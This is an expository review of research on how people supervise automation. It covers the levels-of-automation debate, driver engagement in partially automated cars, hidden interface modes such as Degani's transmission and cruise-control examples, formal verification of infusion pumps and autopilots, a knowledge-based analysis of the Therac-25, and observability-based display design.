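Most participants in those 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), picked out the four studies that used other participants, among them air traffic controllers and airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no consistent difference in the other two. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. They think the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but see little evidence for it in complex work.

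Their comparison includes the least evidence on the most important prediction, which concerns manual performance after the automation fails. Of the five studies, only the one with air traffic controllers measured this, and it found no trend. That is a reason to doubt the prediction, but it is a single result, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Crews ran tests on the plant's pressure relief system, both without automation and with three degrees of it, provided by a computerised procedure system. At one point, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled this no worse, and their awareness improved on the measure the experimenters used.

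Wickens and colleagues' best objection was that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when automation breaks down or gives bad advice. The valve broke, but the procedure system kept working and could have helped the crews deal with the fault. The finding that more automation did not harm the crews' handling of a plant fault still stands, and plant designers need to know that too.

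They also objected to the measure of awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Her answers may also reflect her training more than what she has noticed today. By the definitions in Endsley's theory, that would make the measure partly a test of her mental model.

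Other objections are weaker. Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little attention to the crews' reports of feeling more out of the loop with more automation, but self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know. Each condition had only eight crews, which makes it hard to rule out a real decline in performance, but a small sample does not explain why measured awareness went up. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could have tested only half of the trade-off.

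Neither side has yet shown what happens when professional operators lose highly automated support in a realistic setting. Designers can reasonably expect the trade-off in simple tasks, but for a power station they would do better to switch off the automation in a simulator and see how their own crews cope.

### Whether levels of automation help designers

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that any model based on levels of automation can guide design. Their 2018 paper replies to Kaber, who defends such models while accepting much of the criticism. By their account, he agrees that individual experiments conflict and that researchers should study more realistic work, and he wants finer-grained models that also cover trust and teamwork. He considers the existing models useful and the best that human-factors specialists can offer designers, and he would not discard them without a replacement. Wickens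 also answers Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that researchers can address some of his concerns about the usefulness of the trade-off model by simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a convenient model doesn't help if its predictions are wrong. They think the concept itself may be flawed, so adding detail would not fix it. They point to several airlines that based policies on a fixed ranking of automation levels and later abandoned them. Pilots select the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director separately, and the resulting combinations don't fit a single ranking. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on oil drilling asked whether anyone found the levels useful, nobody said yes.

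Kaber's example of a success is the driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Carmakers and researchers use the scale widely. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) still proposes levels of automation as part of a shared language for designing systems. The criticism applies less to these uses, because a vocabulary can help people agree on who does what without predicting how well anyone will perform. A designer who uses a level to predict how an operator will cope with a failure needs evidence from the same kind of work.

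### Supervised driving

At Level 2 on the SAE scale, a car steers and controls its speed in certain conditions, while the driver watches the road and must take over whenever necessary. The driver is a supervisor, but usually lacks the training of a pilot or plant operator and often has only seconds to respond. With adaptive cruise control alone, she still steers, so she has to look at the road. When the car steers too, she can look away without immediate consequences, but her awareness suffers if she does something else.

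The case for driving automation starts from human error. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, cite an official American survey of 5,471 crashes, which assigned the critical reason for the events before the crash to the driver in 93 per cent of cases. But a crash survey leaves out the times a driver noticed a hazard and avoided it. Automation may prevent some driver errors, but a driver whose attention drifts while supervising it may also miss hazards they would otherwise have avoided. We cannot tell from the survey which effect is larger.

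Researchers have not settled how much attention drifts. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road. Such studies can differ in the road, the length of the drive and what else the driver had to do, and any of these could affect the result. For example, an hour on an empty motorway is closer to Bainbridge's half-hour problem than ten minutes in traffic is.

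Cabrall and colleagues compared the systems that seven carmakers used in about 2017 to keep drivers engaged. Most systems estimated attention indirectly, from the driver's hands on the wheel or the car's position in its lane. Only Cadillac's used a camera pointed at the driver, and Infiniti's appeared not to respond to inattention. Hands on the wheel are weak evidence of awareness, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. A camera can detect that, but like any eye tracker it cannot show whether the driver understands what she is looking at.

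The warnings also escalated slowly. In videos of Tesla's system from that period, a message to hold the steering wheel appeared first, and the first beeps followed about 15 seconds later. After 30 seconds, the system instructed the driver to steer manually, barred her from using automatic steering for the rest of the trip and gradually slowed the car. At 110 km/h, a car travels nearly 460 metres between the first message and the beeps, and more than 900 metres before it begins to slow. Over many journeys, these warnings may teach a driver to keep her hands on the wheel, but they come too late to help her with a hazard already ahead.

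### Changing the display or changing the job

Cabrall and colleagues sorted recommendations for keeping supervisors engaged into six groups and counted how many of the studies they surveyed supported each one. A single study could recommend several approaches. The examples below are illustrative.

| Approach | Example in a car | What it mainly changes | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Do not sell automation that needs constant watching | The task | Under about 5% |
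| Reduce the role | Limit automation to certain roads or short periods | The task | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels | Let the driver feel that she is sharing the steering | The driver's impression of the task | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward people | Practise taking over in a simulator | The driver | About 50% |
| Support understanding | Show which vehicle the car is following | The interface | About 70% or more |
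| Use the surroundings | Warn that an exit ramp is coming up | The interface or the road | About 70% or more |

Researchers far more often recommended helping people supervise than removing the need for supervision, perhaps because they usually study systems that someone has already decided to build. The percentages don't measure how well either approach works.

Interface changes are best suited to gaps in attention and feedback. For the leaking tank, showing the inlet valve's position beside the level would reveal the problem while the level was still steady. Bainbridge suggests showing the target values as well, so the operator can see whether the automation is meeting them. But she points out that an operator will not watch this display either if the automation almost never fails. NASA's slides recommend transparency, with the interface showing the automation's goals, reasons, expected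 results and uncertainty. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display affected the trade-off, but it had too few studies to rule out an effect.

Bainbridge recommends letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time in a simulator if that is impractical, because a display cannot maintain their skills. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general strategies for diagnosis. Practice on the real system is harder to arrange in a car, where an ordinary drive with the automation switched off may be the nearest equivalent.

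Passive thinking is the hardest of the four problems to treat, because designers have to give the supervisor something to think about without adding pointless work. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tried to do this with questions. Eight people supervised a fully automated, simplified air traffic control system. At regular intervals, a yes-or-no question appeared in a window next to the radar screen, with a time limit and a running score. Sarter and Woods had worried that questions used to measure awareness would alter it, and Kim and colleagues set out to produce that effect.

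After the automation failed, people who had answered questions about what the situation meant or what was likely to happen next had significantly smaller peaks in workload, but they did not clearly control the traffic more safely or efficiently. With only eight participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement, so the method is worth testing on a larger scale. Kim and colleagues suggest it may be most promising for training.

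Giving the supervisor more to do can also backfire. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. She also warns against making automation fail on purpose to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it.

Some failures happen too quickly for these remedies. If a process can safely run for several minutes after a fault, the operator has time to work out what is wrong. If it cannot, well-practised manual responses may give her more time. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge concludes that the response must be automatic and reliable, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

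## Testing an interface for hidden states

Even an attentive, well-trained supervisor cannot predict what a machine will do if the interface omits information that determines the machine's behavior. Engineers can look for such omissions on paper, before anyone builds the machine. They list the machine's internal states, note what the interface shows in each one, and work out how the machine would respond in each state to every event, such as a command from the supervisor or an automatic switch. If two states look the same on the interface but lead to different responses to the same event, no supervisor can predict the response from the current display alone.

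Specialists call such a system non-deterministic from the user's point of view, although the machine follows a fixed rule in every case. Degani and colleagues define a mode as a system's "manner of behavior", which makes the two states separate modes even if the designer gave them the same name.

### A transmission with a hidden state

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann illustrated the problem with a vehicle's semi-automatic transmission. In the simplified version below, the driver pushes a lever to shift up from low to medium or high. Within low, the transmission also automatically shifts between three internal states as speed and load change.

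| Internal state | Display | If the driver pushes the lever up | If the transmission shifts up by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | LOW | Goes to M | Goes to L2 |
| L2 | LOW | Goes to M | Goes to L3 |
| L3 | LOW | Goes to H | Does not happen |
| M | MEDIUM | Goes to H | Does not happen |
| H | HIGH | Stays in H | Does not happen |

A driver who sees LOW and pushes the lever will get medium from L1 or L2 but high from L3. Even if she has memorized the table, she can't tell which of the first three rows applies. If she usually pushes the lever early, she will get medium every time and may conclude that one push always shifts up one step.

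The designer can fix this by giving L3 its own label, such as LOW 2. L1 and L2 can share the label LOW 1, because the lever does the same thing in both. The driver can then predict the result of a push from the label alone.

When the display reads LOW 1, the driver still cannot predict whether the next automatic shift will change the label. It stays at LOW 1 if the transmission is in L1 but changes to LOW 2 if the transmission is in L2. If she needs to predict this as well, L1 and L2 also need separate labels. Before testing the display, the designer has to decide which responses the driver must be able to predict. Showing every internal state would avoid this decision but fill the display with distinctions the driver may never use.

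The designer could also change the transmission so that a push from L3 leads to medium. The three low states would then respond to the lever in the same way, and the original display would be enough.

### When memory would do instead

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident from Degani's own driving. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60, which overrode the cruise control without disengaging it. About ten miles later he took his exit, took his foot off the accelerator and let the car slow down on the ramp. When the car's speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again with a jolt. He lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

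The car had two states that looked alike. In one, the cruise control was switched on but the driver had not set a speed. In the other, it had a set speed of 40 and the car was still going faster than that. The switches were in the same position in both, and no indicator distinguished them. With the driver's foot off the pedal, the car would keep slowing down in the first state, but in the second it would slow to 40 and hold that speed. As Andre and Degani point out, even a driver with a complete and accurate model of the system could not have told from the interface which would happen. A light that came on whenever the cruise control was engaged would have distinguished the two states.

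Degani could also have predicted the jolt by remembering that he had pressed the set-speed button. Memory can replace an indication if the supervisor could observe the events that separate the two states, as a driver can with her own button presses. The transmission moves from L2 to L3 by itself, so its driver could keep track only if she felt every shift and counted the downshifts too.

Andre and Degani set a stricter standard for designers, which is that the display should make memory unnecessary. This makes sense when the event that determines the automation's behavior may have happened ten miles back, or when the supervisor on the previous shift pressed the button. It seems too strict for a choice the supervisor made two seconds ago, since each extra indication draws her attention away from the others.

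A supervisor who has lost track of the system's state can sometimes force it into a known one. Switching this cruise control off always returns the car to manual control, so a driver who is unsure of its state doesn't need to find out first. But she has to realise that she is unsure, and Degani didn't, because he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged.

### Running the machine and the user's model together

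A table of states and displays shows whether the interface is sufficient for someone who knows all the rules. Degani and Heymann's verification method also tests what a user believes. It needs a model of the machine, with all its states and transitions, and a model of the user's beliefs, with only the states and transitions she has learned from the display and training. The analyst also groups the machine's states by which ones the user must tell apart to do her task.

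The analyst starts both models in their initial states, applies an event to both and records the resulting pair of states. She repeats this for every event from every new pair until no new pairs turn up. Three kinds of mismatch can appear along the way:

- **Error state:** the user's model is in one mode and the machine is in another.
- **Blocking state:** the machine can make a transition that the user's model lacks.
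- **Augmenting state:** the user's model contains a transition that the machine will not make.

Suppose the manual for the transmission says that each push of the lever moves it up one step. The machine model and the user's model both begin in low. Two automatic shifts take the machine to L3, while the user's model stays in low. A push then takes the machine to high and the user's model to medium, and this mismatch is an error state. The driver can see the mistake when the display shows HIGH, but only after the transmission has changed.

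The approach mode in Sarter and Woods's simulator illustrates the other two faults. If a pilot knew no way to disengage the mode, the pilot's model would produce blocking states. If a pilot expected a second press of the button to disengage it, the model would produce an augmenting state.

The procedure does not show whether to change the display, the training or the machine. Better training would be enough for the approach mode, because the button's actual behaviour follows a fixed rule. Correcting the manual would not be enough for the transmission, because the driver would learn that a push from low leads to medium or high but still could not predict which.

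### Automating the search

An analyst can check five states by hand, but a system of 20 components with two settings each has 2²⁰ possible combinations, just over a million, and a system of 30 has more than a billion. Model checking automates the checking. The analyst writes a model of the system, then states a property it should have in a notation that can express what is always or eventually true. A program then searches every state the model can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which lists the steps that led to the violation.

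Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, reviewed such work in 2013. One of their examples is an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. José Campos and Michael Harrison identified three messages on the top line of its screen that indicated delivery. They then checked this property:

Always: (the pump is delivering) ⇔ (the top line shows message 1, 2 or 3)

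The double arrow means "if and only if", so the property requires the message to appear whenever the pump is delivering and at no other time. The property was false. In the counterexample, the user pressed a function key that replaced the top line with a different message while the pump kept delivering. A nurse who then looked at the top line would not have known the patient was still receiving the drug.

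Some properties concern what a user can do. For a syringe pump with 54 interface states, Campos and Harrison checked that a user could get from each state to every other. They needed a separate property for each pair, 2,862 counting both directions, and the pump satisfied them all. Tools can generate such properties from templates. In *Supporting the analysis of safety critical user interfaces*, Campos, Fayollas and colleagues explore three tools for analysing interfaces in safety-critical systems.

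Researchers have also applied model checking to airliners' autopilots by comparing the real logic with a simplified version of what pilots believe. The MD-88 can climb in different pitch modes, including one that holds vertical speed and one that holds airspeed. If altitude capture is armed, the autopilot should level off at the altitude the crew selected. A pilot who misunderstands how changing the pitch mode affects the capture may expect the aircraft to level off when it will keep climbing, possibly into another aircraft's airspace. According to Bolton and colleagues, two groups using different model checkers reproduced conditions that can lead to such altitude violations. Another analysis reproduced a fault in the speed protection of an older version of the Airbus A320.

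These results show that the method can find dangerous faults in the logic of real aircraft. They are weaker evidence that it would find faults nobody suspects, because researchers already knew about these problems and could have built their models around them. A more demanding test would be to have analysts list the faults they find in a new autopilot's design before it flies, then compare that list with the surprises pilots later report.

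In a telephone system, Jan Bredereke found an augmenting state created by features that each make sense by themselves. A caller who knows that she can put people on hold puts a friend on hold and rings the emergency services for advice. She then tries to put the emergency operator on hold so that she can pass on the advice, but the system does not allow emergency numbers to be put on hold.

Engineers can also reverse the process to find the least an interface must show. In Heymann and Degani's algorithm, as Bolton and colleagues describe it, the analyst first assigns the machine's states to classes that the user must distinguish. The algorithm then merges states within each class wherever this creates no inconsistency that could confuse the user. The result specifies what the user must know about the machine's behaviour and what the interface must display.

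### Describing what an operator can know

In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Yoram Moses and Marcia Shamo analyze hidden states in terms of what the operator knows. They adapted a theory that computer scientists developed for networks of machines. At any moment, each participant has a local state, which contains all the information available to it. The operator's local state contains what she can see on the interface. The global state consists of the local states of the operator, the automation and the environment.

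A run is one possible history of the whole system, and a point (r, m) is the moment m in run r. Two points are indistinguishable to the operator if her local state is the same at both. The possible-worlds definition then says that she knows a fact if it is true at every point that she cannot distinguish from the present one:

Kφ holds at (r, m) ⇔ φ holds at every (r′, m′) where her local state is the same as at (r, m)

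Here φ is any statement about the system, and Kφ means that the operator knows φ. For example, a driver sees that the warning light for low brake fluid is off. A slow leak is compatible with this, so she does not know that the system isn't leaking. She does know that the fluid is above the critical level if the light is reliable, but not if it can fail, because low fluid is then also compatible with the light being off.

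Under this definition, however, a person knows every logical consequence of what she knows, a property logicians call logical omniscience. For example, a chess player with unlimited reasoning power would know the outcome after the first move. The definition also makes all knowledge true, so it cannot describe an operator misled by a faulty indicator.

Moses and Shamo therefore add a second, more limited kind of knowledge, which they build up in three tiers. The tank controller from earlier sections, whose drain should open at 80 per cent if the pump is running, can illustrate them:

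| Tier | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed facts | What the interface shows | The level is 83%, the pump is on and the drain is shut |
| Automatic conclusions | What a competent operator sees at once | The level is above 80% |
| One step of deduction | What follows from applying a rule in her mental model once | The drain should be open, so something is wrong |

The operator cannot use a conclusion from the third tier to make another deduction. If she must also work out that the fault will make the tank overflow, the analyst must give her a single rule that leads directly to that conclusion, or the designer must display the intermediate conclusion. Moses and Shamo chose this limit because operators often have little time to think. The limit is rough, since an operator with a few quiet minutes can reason further. It also restricts only the length of a chain of reasoning,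 so an analyst could give an operator 200 rules and assume that she applies them all at once. Moses and Shamo leave open how many separate deductions a person can manage at once.

They use two tests to decide whether the operator's knowledge is good enough. It is sound if every displayed fact and automatic conclusion is true and every rule in her mental model holds throughout the system. It is adequate if it is sound and she also recognises every unacceptable state of the system when it occurs. If we write K̂ for this limited knowledge and "bad" for "the system is in an unacceptable state", adequacy requires both of the following:

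- bad ⇒ K̂(bad), so she never misses a problem.
- K̂(bad) ⇒ bad, so she never raises a false alarm.

An operator could satisfy the first condition by treating every situation as an emergency, but she would fail the second.

Moses and Shamo then prove that if an operator's limited knowledge is sound, she also knows everything in it by the possible-worlds definition. Her conclusions depend only on her local state, so she draws the same ones at every point that looks the same to her. If her knowledge is sound, those conclusions are true at all of these points, as the possible-worlds definition requires.

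The theorem is most useful to designers for proving that an interface is insufficient. If an ideal reasoner could not recognise a bad state from the information available, no real operator can do so soundly, whatever rules we give her. The analyst therefore does not need to know how people actually reason. Proving that an interface is sufficient for real operators is harder, because one that is sufficient for an ideal reasoner may still be too demanding for a person.

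### One light for the landing gear

Moses and Shamo illustrate adequacy with an example about aircraft wheels. The wheels take time to move, and it is only safe to land once they have locked in the down position. A designer who wants to save money overlooks this and reasons that one "wheels up" light should be enough, since the wheels are either up or down.

| Wheels | "Wheels up" light | Safe to land? |
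|---|---|---|
| Up | On | No |
| Moving | Off | No |
| Locked down | Off | Yes |

When the light is off, the pilot knows that the wheels are not up, but she cannot tell whether they are moving or locked, because everything she can see is consistent with both. If she is about to land with the wheels still moving, she cannot recognise that the state is unacceptable, so her knowledge is inadequate.

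She might remember lowering the wheels half a minute ago and conclude that they have had time to lock. That conclusion is reasonable in normal operation, but it is wrong if the mechanism jams halfway, which is when she most needs to know whether the wheels are locked.

The designer could fix the display by adding a second light for "locked down", or by keeping one light and making it mean "locked down". That single light would be on in the last row and off in the other two, so the pilot could tell whether she can land. But she could not tell whether the wheels are up or still moving, which she may need to know after takeoff.

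The two lights also fail differently. If the "wheels up" light burns out, the pilot may think her wheels are down when they are up. If the "locked down" light burns out, she may abandon a landing that would have been safe. Both failures make her knowledge unsound, but the second is usually much less dangerous.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Moses and Shamo, who take the facts from Nancy Leveson's book *Safeware*, analyse a fault involved in two of the accidents. After the operator finished entering the treatment data, she went back and changed one or more values so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine treated the patient according to the old ones.

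In their model, the operator's local state has two parts. One records whether she has entered data and whether she has since changed it, and the other whether the machine appears to be not ready, ready or treating. The machine's local state records whether it holds treatment data, whether that data is new, and its own status. The model then allows these two runs:

| | Safe run | Dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
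| Entering data | She enters the data and the machine processes it | She enters the data |
| Editing | She changes the data and the machine processes the change | She changes the data while the machine is processing the original |
| What the interface shows | Edited data complete, system ready | Edited data complete, system ready |
| What the machine will use | The edited values | The original values |
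| After she starts treatment | The patient receives the treatment on the screen | The patient receives a different treatment |

The operator's knowledge is unsound in the dangerous run even before treatment begins, because she accepts the interface's indication that the system is ready when the machine has not processed her change. Once she starts treatment, the system is in an unacceptable state, but her local state is the same as in the safe run, so she does not know that anything is wrong, even by the possible-worlds definition. The theorem implies that no set of rules in her head could make her knowledge adequate.

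This proof assumes that the operator's local state contains only what the interface currently shows. A real operator might also have remembered how quickly she made the change, much as a driver can remember setting the cruise control. If someone had told her about the fault, she could have waited before starting treatment. So a warning could have reduced the danger, but patients' safety would still have depended on an operator never hurrying.

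Moses and Shamo repair the design by making the machine's processing visible. When the operator changes a value, the ready indicator turns red, and the machine displays a "data ready" signal only after it has processed the new data. Safe and dangerous runs now look different to the operator. Whenever she concludes from the signal that the system is ready, she is right, so her knowledge can be both sound and adequate.

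They also suggest that a change to the data might disable further action until the machine has processed it. This would protect the patient even if the operator did not look at the indicator. Their proof needs only the signal, but disabling action is preferable for a machine that can kill someone.

Both repairs could fail if they relied on the original machine's record of edits, which never registered the quick edit. The new indicator could then show that the system was ready when it was not. The engineers would have to correct how the machine detects changes, or give the indicator an independent way to compare the values on the screen with those the machine will use.

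### What the tests take for granted

All these tests assume that the supervisor reads the display correctly. Moses and Shamo say that they take the quality and visibility of the display as given, and do not recommend adding an indicator for every fact an operator needs. A test for hidden states could therefore have passed the HOLD label that the pilots of Asiana Flight 214 missed.

Degani and Heymann's procedure also requires the analyst to write down the user's model. She can take it from a manual or a training course, but then she is testing what users should believe. Bolton and colleagues mention questionnaires as another source. They also repeat Donald Norman's objection that real mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for people to "run" in their heads. Two pilots may have different models, and a pilot may state a rule correctly in a classroom but forget it in flight.

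To account for forgetting, Denis Javaux started with a model of everything the operator needs to know and let the rules she seldom uses fade from it. The faded model led to mode confusion with an autopilot in rare conditions. This approach is more realistic than assuming perfect recall, though the analyst still has to estimate how fast people forget. Bolton, Zheng and Kang, in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, address a related gap, because a proof that an operator's error can cause an accident does not show how likely that error is.

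The model of the machine may also be wrong. If the analyst leaves out a transition, the program may miss a real fault or report one that doesn't exist. Even a short specification is easy to get wrong. Moses and Shamo's symbolic definition of the Therac-25's unacceptable state covers any state in which the machine is treating and has not processed modified data. Read literally, this includes every ordinary treatment in which nobody modified anything. Their description in words adds the missing condition, that the operator has changed the data, but a computer would have checked the symbolic definition.

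A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If the model of the machine is accurate and two states that require different actions look identical, the supervisor lacks information she needs, and the designer can establish this without an experiment with users. The missing information may or may not cause trouble in practice, and Bolton and colleagues recommend that usability experts examine each violation. If the interface passes, the designer knows only that the necessary information is there, and still has to find out whether people notice it, understand it and use it in time.

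Model size also limits these tests. Each component added to a model multiplies the number of states, and adding a model of the user multiplies it again, so the autopilot studies used heavily simplified models of both the system and the user. Model checkers can represent large sets of states compactly, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. They also work best when the analyst can list the states, as with a lever or a set of wheels, but an aircraft's speed and altitude vary continuously. The techniques available in 2013 could handle no more than about half a dozen continuous quantities at once.

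## Choosing what to display in continuously changing systems

Engineers can compare the states of a transmission two at a time, but they cannot list every speed a car might reach. For systems that change continuously, they can use observability, a concept from control engineering. A system is observable if someone who watches its outputs over time can work out its whole internal state.

Suppose the only measured output of a tank is its level, which is rising by two litres a minute. An observer can tell that inflow exceeds outflow by two litres a minute, but not whether five litres are entering and three leaving, or twelve entering and ten leaving. The tank is therefore not observable. The observer can still use the level to predict when the tank will overflow at the current rate, so whether the individual flow rates matter depends on the observer's task.

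Design guides usually state their aims more loosely. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* calls for clear information, meaningful alerts and intuitive controls so that operators can monitor the accelerator, detect abnormalities and select the right action. These aims are sensible, but a designer can't use them to prove that a display lacks something.

Meeko Oishi, a control engineer, and her collaborators have developed a test of whether a user can reconstruct and predict the states that matter to the task. Eskandari and Oishi (2011) published early work on it in *Computing observable and predictable subspaces to evaluate user-interfaces of LTI systems*. Eskandari, Wang and Dumont (2013) also treated the user as an observer in *Modeling the User as an Observer to Determine Display Information Requirements*. In *Assessing information availability for user-interfaces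 of shared control systems under reference tracking*, Oishi (2014) considers the case where the user supplies a target and the automation works out the detailed commands. Engineers normally assume that an observer knows the commands going into a system, but a supervisor often doesn't, so Oishi used a branch of observer theory that allows for unknown inputs.

### The user information index

In their 2020 paper on trust-based interface design, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues treat an interface as a choice of outputs. Two equations describe the system:

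ẋ = Ax + Bu

y = C_S x

Here x is a list of numbers describing the internal state, and ẋ is how fast each is changing. A describes how the state changes by itself, u contains the automation's low-level commands, and B describes their effect. S is the set of quantities the designer has chosen to display, C_S picks them out of the state, and y is what the user sees. In this model, the user has situation awareness if she can reconstruct the part of the state her task requires and how fast it is changing.

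The operator can learn more than the displayed numbers by watching how they change. If s is the row of C_S that picks out one quantity, that quantity is sx and its rate of change is sAx + sBu. When sB is zero, no command affects the rate directly, so she can learn another fact about the state from it. She can do the same with the rate of change of that rate, and so on, until a command enters the equation. She then can't tell how much of the change comes from the state and how much from a command she cannot see. The derivatives before that point are called "unforced".

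The analyst puts the rows for all the displayed quantities and their unforced derivatives (s, sA, sA² and so on) into a matrix T(S). The user information index is the rank of this matrix, which is the number of independent rows:

Γ(S) = rank T(S)

To test a display, the analyst adds the variables the task requires, S_task, and calculates the index again. The display passes if

Γ(S ∪ S_task) = Γ(S)

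If the index rises, the task requires something the user could not have worked out from the display. If it stays the same, she could already work out everything the task requires, including anything not shown on the screen.

### A remotely driven robot

A robot moves along a straight track while its camera turns independently. Its operator must keep its speed above a minimum. The state consists of position p, velocity v, acceleration a and camera heading θ, and the automation controls how fast the acceleration and heading change:

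ṗ = v,  v̇ = a,  ȧ = u₁,  θ̇ = u₂

If the display shows only position, differentiating it once gives velocity and differentiating it twice gives acceleration. The third derivative contains the unknown command u₁, so the differentiation stops there. Position therefore provides three independent quantities, and adding velocity to the display provides no new information.

| Display | What the operator can work out | Index | Index after adding velocity | Passes? |
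|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Position, velocity, acceleration | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Velocity | Velocity, acceleration | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | 1 | 2 | No |
| Camera heading | Camera heading | 1 | 3 | No |
| Acceleration and heading | Acceleration, heading | 2 | 3 | No |

An operator who sees the position go from 10 to 12 to 14 metres at one-second intervals knows that the robot is moving at 2 metres per second. If she saw only an acceleration of zero, she would know that the speed was steady, but not whether it was 0.5 or 3 metres per second. She could not work out the speed from the camera heading either, because the two are unrelated.

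Four quantities (position, velocity, acceleration and heading) give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible displays, not counting a blank one. Any display that includes position or velocity passes. Only three include neither (acceleration alone, heading alone, and the two together), so 12 of the 15 pass.

The operator could also calculate speed from acceleration if she knew that the robot had started at rest and she had tracked its acceleration ever since. But a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared in the acceleration reading would make her estimate wrong by 3 metres per second after one minute. The index excludes such calculations because they depend on a starting value that the display does not show.

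An operator who knows velocity and acceleration can also predict the robot's future velocity. If the robot is moving at 1.4 metres per second, slowing by 0.2 every second, and the minimum speed is 1.0, she has two seconds to act.

Passing the rank test does not always guarantee that the operator can predict what the system will do next. *User-interface design for MIMO LTI human-automation systems through sensor placement* (Vinod, Summers and Oishi, 2016), a forerunner of the trust-based method, treats the rank condition as necessary, and as sufficient when the quantities the user cannot work out have no effect on those the user can. The camera heading meets this requirement because it does not affect the robot's motion. If the motor lost power as it heated up, the position display would still pass the rank test, but without the temperature the operator could not tell how the acceleration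 was about to change. The paper's derivation also has the interface show a signal that the automation computes from the path the user has requested, so a display of "position alone" may need to show more than position.

### Trust and the smallest adequate display

The designer looks for the display with the fewest items among the 12 adequate ones. The 2020 method adds a constraint that depends on how much the user trusts the automation.

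The 2016 paper explains the reasoning. In normal conditions, a trained user can leave most of the work to the automation, so the display should let her reconstruct little beyond what her task requires. In unusual conditions, she may not understand what the automation is doing, so the display should let her reconstruct as much of the state as possible. A designer could express intermediate levels of trust by setting a minimum index that rises as trust falls. For the robot, this gives:

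| Minimum index | Smallest adequate display |
|---|---|
| 2 | Velocity or position |
| 3 | Position |
| 4 | Position and camera heading |

Vinod and colleagues prove that when a display has to reveal as much as possible, the choice of what to show no longer depends on the task. So the least trusting operator sees the camera heading, even though it has nothing to do with speed.

Users' trust in automation seems a poor reason to show them less information. The captain of Asiana Flight 214 trusted the autothrottle to maintain his airspeed, but it did not. Trusting users see the least reason to look elsewhere for information removed from their displays. It would be safer to base the minimum information displayed on how reliable the automation has proved in the same conditions, rather than on the user's trust.

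Searching for the smallest display is easy when a robot has only 15 possible displays, but 20 candidate readings give about a million, and 118 give about 3 × 10³⁵. Two properties of the index make the search easier. Adding a reading never lowers the index, and the amount a reading adds never grows as other readings are added to the display. The second property is called submodularity. For example, velocity adds two to the index of a blank display, one if the display already shows acceleration, and nothing if it already shows position.

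A "greedy" algorithm takes advantage of this by repeatedly adding whichever reading raises the index most. It may not find the smallest display, but with eight candidate readings and a requirement for the highest possible index, the result is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or about 2.7, times as large as necessary. For a trusting user, the designer can instead try displays from smallest to largest. She never has to try one with more items than the task has variables, because showing those variables directly always passes.

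### Drones and a power grid

The 2016 paper applies the method to four simulated drones flying in formation. The operator steers the leader, the second and third drones follow it, and the fourth follows the third. The display could show up to eight readings, the position and speed of each drone. If the operator trusts the automation and the readings are exact, the smallest adequate display shows only the leader's position, whether the task is to fly the leader to a point or to follow a planned path at a planned speed.

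When the readings are noisy, Vinod and colleagues choose the display that leaves the least uncertainty instead of the one with the fewest items. In that case, the trusting operator needs the leader's speed as well as its position.

The paper reports that the positions of the second and fourth drones reveal all eight quantities to an operator who does not trust the automation, but its equations for the fleet do not support this. The leader's command first appears in the third derivative of the second drone's position, so that position provides three facts. The fourth drone is one link further away, so its position provides four. Together they provide at most seven, so by the paper's definition the operator needs a third reading, such as the leader's position. The two positions would be enough only for someone who also knew the command going to the leader.

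For noisy readings, the choice is the speeds of the same two drones, which provide five facts at most. If each follower responds only to its distance and speed relative to another drone, shifting the whole formation 100 metres to one side changes none of the speeds, so no set of speeds can show where the fleet is. This mistake does not affect the definition of the index, but it shows why even a "correct" display needs an independent check.

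Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues tested the 2020 method on a much larger system, the IEEE 118-bus network, a standard power grid model in which buses are the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. For several operating scenarios, they used their algorithms to construct displays that satisfy the awareness and trust conditions by design. The test shows that designers can apply the method to a system with far too many possible displays to check one by one, but not that an operator could run a grid with the displays it produces.

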